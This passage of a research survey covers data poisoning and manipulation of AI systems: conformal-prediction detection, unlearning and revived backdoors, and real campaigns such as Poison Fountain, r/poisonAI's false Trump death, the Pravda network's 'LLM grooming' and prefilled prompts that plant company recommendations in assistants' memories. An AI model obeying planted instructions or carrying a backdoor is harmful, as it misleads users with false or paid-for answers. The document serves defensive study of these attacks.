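*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* proves that an attack on a labelled dataset becomes detectable if it works well enough. Its test uses conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels instead of just one. At the 95% level, the set contains the true label at least 95% of the time.

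The test builds one set of plausible labels from data known to be clean and another from the suspect data. If both datasets are clean and independent, both sets contain the true label at least 0.95² ≈ 90% of the time, so they should fail to overlap on at most about 10% of inputs. When an input contains the trigger and the attack is effective, the set from the suspect data contains only the attacker's label and the set from the clean data excludes it, so the two sets don't overlap.

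This conclusion follows largely from the paper's definition of an effective attack, which requires that the poisoned data make the attacker's label the only plausible one and that the clean data rule it out. An attack that only makes a wrong label more likely can fall outside the proof. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of labels and an attacker who alters existing examples. In practice, the auditor needs clean comparison data and an input that contains the trigger, so the test can flag a suspicious input but cannot discover an unknown trigger.

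The experiments used only images. One attack, Witches' Brew, makes tiny changes to training images so that the model misclassifies a chosen target. The attack succeeded 35% of the time. The test missed 9% of the poisoned cases and raised false alarms on 3% of clean ones. For images with a visible patch, the test's error rates were similar to those of the best existing defence. But it also flagged 9.8% of patched photographs when the training set treated as poisoned contained no poison, so the patch itself caused some of the alarms.

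### Deleting, retraining and unlearning

Deleting the right documents repairs a retrieval index almost completely, as the RAGOrigin results show. The operator must also clear cached answers and any memories derived from the documents, and stop the next crawl from bringing the same pages back.

Deleting a file from a training set does not change a model that has already learned from it. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without the poisoned data, starting from a point before the poison entered. This works only if the developer has found enough of the poison. Partitioned training would reduce the computation needed, because removing one example requires retraining only the model for its group.

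Unlearning tries to avoid a full retraining by adjusting a model's parameters towards what they would have been if it had never seen certain examples. Some methods calculate the adjustment with influence functions. Rubinstein and Hopkins did not test this on a backdoored language model, but the underestimates they measured suggest that such methods could leave part of the poison's effect in place. A developer must also supply the list of examples to forget, which tracing often fails to produce.

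Further training on clean data doesn't require such a list, but it weakened the bug-fixing agents' backdoors without removing them. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* also cites earlier work in which further training could not remove the errors in poisoned models.

A backdoor that seems to be gone may also return. Sanderson and colleagues, for example, revived one with a poisoned reward model. A low attack success rate after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. A stricter test would be to train the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and check whether it relearns the behaviour faster than a model that never had it.

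## Attempts outside the laboratory

Activists, marketers and publishers aligned with governments have tried to get false or promotional text into AI systems. Writers describing these attempts often attribute false answers to poisoned training data, even when the system had only read a web page. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked its author the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours. No developer retrains and releases a model that quickly, so the chatbots must have found the page through live search, not in their training data as the post's title suggests.

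### Telling retrieval from training

An investigator can separate the two routes by asking a model the same question with web search on and off, and by asking it to models trained before and after the campaign began.

| Model's training data | Web search | Likely source of a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ends before the campaign | On | Live retrieval, if the model answers correctly with search off |
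| Ends before the campaign | Off | An older version of the claim, or a guess |
| Covers the campaign | Off | Possibly training on the campaign's text |
| Covers the campaign | On | Either route |

The third case needs a control, because newer models differ from older ones in many ways. Suppose that, with search off, an older model repeats a campaign's claims in 4% of answers and a newer one does so in 10%. If the rate for similar claims that the campaign never spread also rises, from 4% to 9%, the campaign accounts for only about one of the six extra percentage points.

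The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with search turned off, using 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. Anthropic's Claude models scored best, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. Live search can't explain these differences, and deliberate planting may not either, since a model could learn the same claims from ordinary Russian news.

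### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a protest project that began in January 2026. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to text meant to damage any model trained on it. A member told The Register that this text is code with logic errors and other bugs, and that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies.

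The project and its aims are public, but the number of sites that have added the links is unknown, and there is no evidence that the text has passed any developer's filters. In August 2026, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* still described damage to future models as a possibility.

The project's faulty code has no trigger, so it would probably have to make up a substantial share of the code in the corpus to do much harm. A developer who recognised the source could also remove everything from it at once. Searching a public crawl for the project's text would show whether it had achieved inclusion. Measuring its effect would be much harder, because every model writes some faulty code, and would require comparing two models whose training data differed only in the poison.

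### A false death in a search summary

Members of the Reddit group r/poisonAI post absurd stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The group started in January 2026 and had about 45,000 subscribers when Tom's Guide published *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*. One story was that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after JD Vance bit him. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes summaries above search results, then told users that Trump was dead.

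This attempt passed all three stages through live retrieval. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) dates the incident to June 25 and reports that the answer cited an article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The death had supposedly happened less than three weeks earlier, too recently for a model to have learned about it in training. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and corrected the result.

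The Reddit posts may have contributed only indirectly. Tom's Guide says the summary drew on Reddit, but the incident record lists the WKNA49 article as the source of the false claim. That article presented the joke as a news report, which probably made the system more likely to repeat it as fact.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) quotes a Monash University researcher who calls such attacks "pretty effective". One success is weak evidence for that, because the coverage does not report how many of the group's other stories failed. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because its posts are clearly satire.

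Marketers use Reddit in a similar way. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, describes companies filling a health forum with promotional and fake posts. The posts are documented, but showing that they changed a chatbot's advice would require asking it the same health questions with and without those threads in the search results.

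### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots rather than people (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Critics call this tactic "LLM grooming". The conclusion about motive is an inference from the network's output and small readership.

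In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5% of answers, refuted it in 48.2% and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%. The audit did not establish that the chatbots had been trained on the network's articles, because a chatbot with web search can repeat an article it was never trained on. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) nevertheless reported that the articles had entered the training data.

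Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed the audit. They complained that NewsGuard had not published all its questions or its scoring rules, and that it had used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. They offered a different explanation, the data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns mostly poor ones.

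Researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each one four times from each of two cities, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers citing Pravda sites were responses to the ten questions about narrow claims, five of them taken from NewsGuard's audit. The other three questions were about widely debunked claims.

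Only four of the 34 answers that cited Pravda used the link to support the false claim, so the other 30 showed attribution without realisation. About a third of those 30 presented the Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports", which still gives it some credibility. The remaining 17 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. They could have come from training, another website or a guess, and the study had no comparison with search off to distinguish these sources.

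The flooding and data-void explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. A flood puts pages into the search index, and a void lets them rank highly because they have little competition. Alyukov and colleagues argue that the network does not seem to target voids, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. But a publisher of millions of articles will fill many voids without aiming at them. The study's results are good evidence that the flood has not changed chatbots' answers generally, but weaker evidence that it is harmless, because without it some of those narrow searches might have returned nothing false.

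Researchers could measure each cause by rerunning the searches with the Pravda pages removed, and again with accurate pages added. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, an audit of four models on 63 fabricated stories, provides indirect evidence on the effect of accurate pages. The models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which probably have better coverage anyway, so the fact-checks may not account for the whole difference.

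More recent results are fairly reassuring. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots with web access on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, asking one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They failed to challenge a story less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the answers probably depended mostly on live search.

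Marcus describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 cited the Pravda network in response to two of seven prompts, even though it could explain that the network was untrustworthy. This suggests that the problem was in retrieval, since what the model had learned in training was correct.

### What has reached the training data

Pages from the Pravda network have been included in at least one major source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Common Crawl collects around two billion items a month, so even if all 40,000 were in a single month's crawl, they would make up only about 0.002% of it.

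DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from these pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. The researchers instead checked for older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and seeing whether it produced the rest.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
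|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian state outlet RT on supposed US biolabs | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Main site of Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a network of pro-China sites | Pages checked had no article text | No |
| Press release for a Chinese state documentary, on a Glassbridge site | Yes | Almost word for word |

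The Glassbridge articles were missing because the sites load their text with scripts, as most of the advertisements that Graf and colleagues studied did.

DFRLab concludes that training data "has already been compromised". The RT result is strong evidence that Llama's training data included the article or a copy of it. It does not show that the model would endorse the biolab story if a user asked about it, because continuing a text is a different task from answering a question. The Doppelgänger result is also ambiguous, because Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

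Some developers now filter out this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and screened Russian-language text by topic. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia articles and notes on X link to the network, so its claims can still enter a corpus through sites that no developer would block.

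The best evidence that outside text has changed deployed models through training comes from research on Chinese state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared state-scripted and state-curated news with CulturaX, a public training dataset. It found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese portion. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of them.

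The researchers then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. To measure the effect on answers, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on Chinese text, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates and random Chinese web pages both had weaker effects. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese before, so the same number of articles would probably have less effect on a model that had seen more.

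For commercial models, the evidence is correlational. GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models questioned in the local language were more positive about governments with tighter control of the media. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single result is decisive, and they believe the influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". Governments wrote state media articles to sway people, and developers collected them along with everything else. Some smaller languages may be more exposed than Chinese. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

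### Recommendations planted in memory

Ordinary companies have tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. For *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. Typically, the link was behind a button offering to summarise a page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

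The laboratory attacks on memory hid their instructions in documents. These links put the instruction in the user's message, so a rule against saving memories based only on a document would not apply. The assistant has no obvious way to detect that the user did not write the request.

Microsoft observed the attempts and demonstrated a stored entry using a fictional website. It did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the entries, or whether any recommendation changed. Its story of a finance chief who signs a costly contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. Results varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier.

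The assistant retrieves the entry from the user's own memory store, so the entry's influence is much easier to test than a training effect. A user can look for the entry in the list of saved memories, then ask for the same recommendation with memory on and off. Turning off web search would not remove the influence.

### No confirmed case in pretraining

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of outsiders deliberately changing a deployed language model by poisoning its pretraining data. The four main cases in *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a survey for an Israeli security institute, do not include one either. One is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users corrupted in 2016 by talking to it after its release. In two others, a study of medical dosing models and the work on Wikipedia and LAION, researchers demonstrated weaknesses. The fourth is the Pravda network.

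The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no poisoning has occurred. Outsiders rarely have access to a commercial model's training data, and a developer who found poisoned data would have little reason to announce it. A backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears, and a slight preference for a product or government looks much like ordinary bias. Months or years also pass between an attacker planting a page and a developer releasing a model trained on it.

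Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a successful case exists, and that 10% of such cases would have become public. Hearing of none should lower the 20% only to about 18%. If 90% would have become public, it should fall to about 2%. The lack of public cases is therefore better evidence against crude damage, such as a popular model that writes gibberish, than against a backdoor with a rare trigger.
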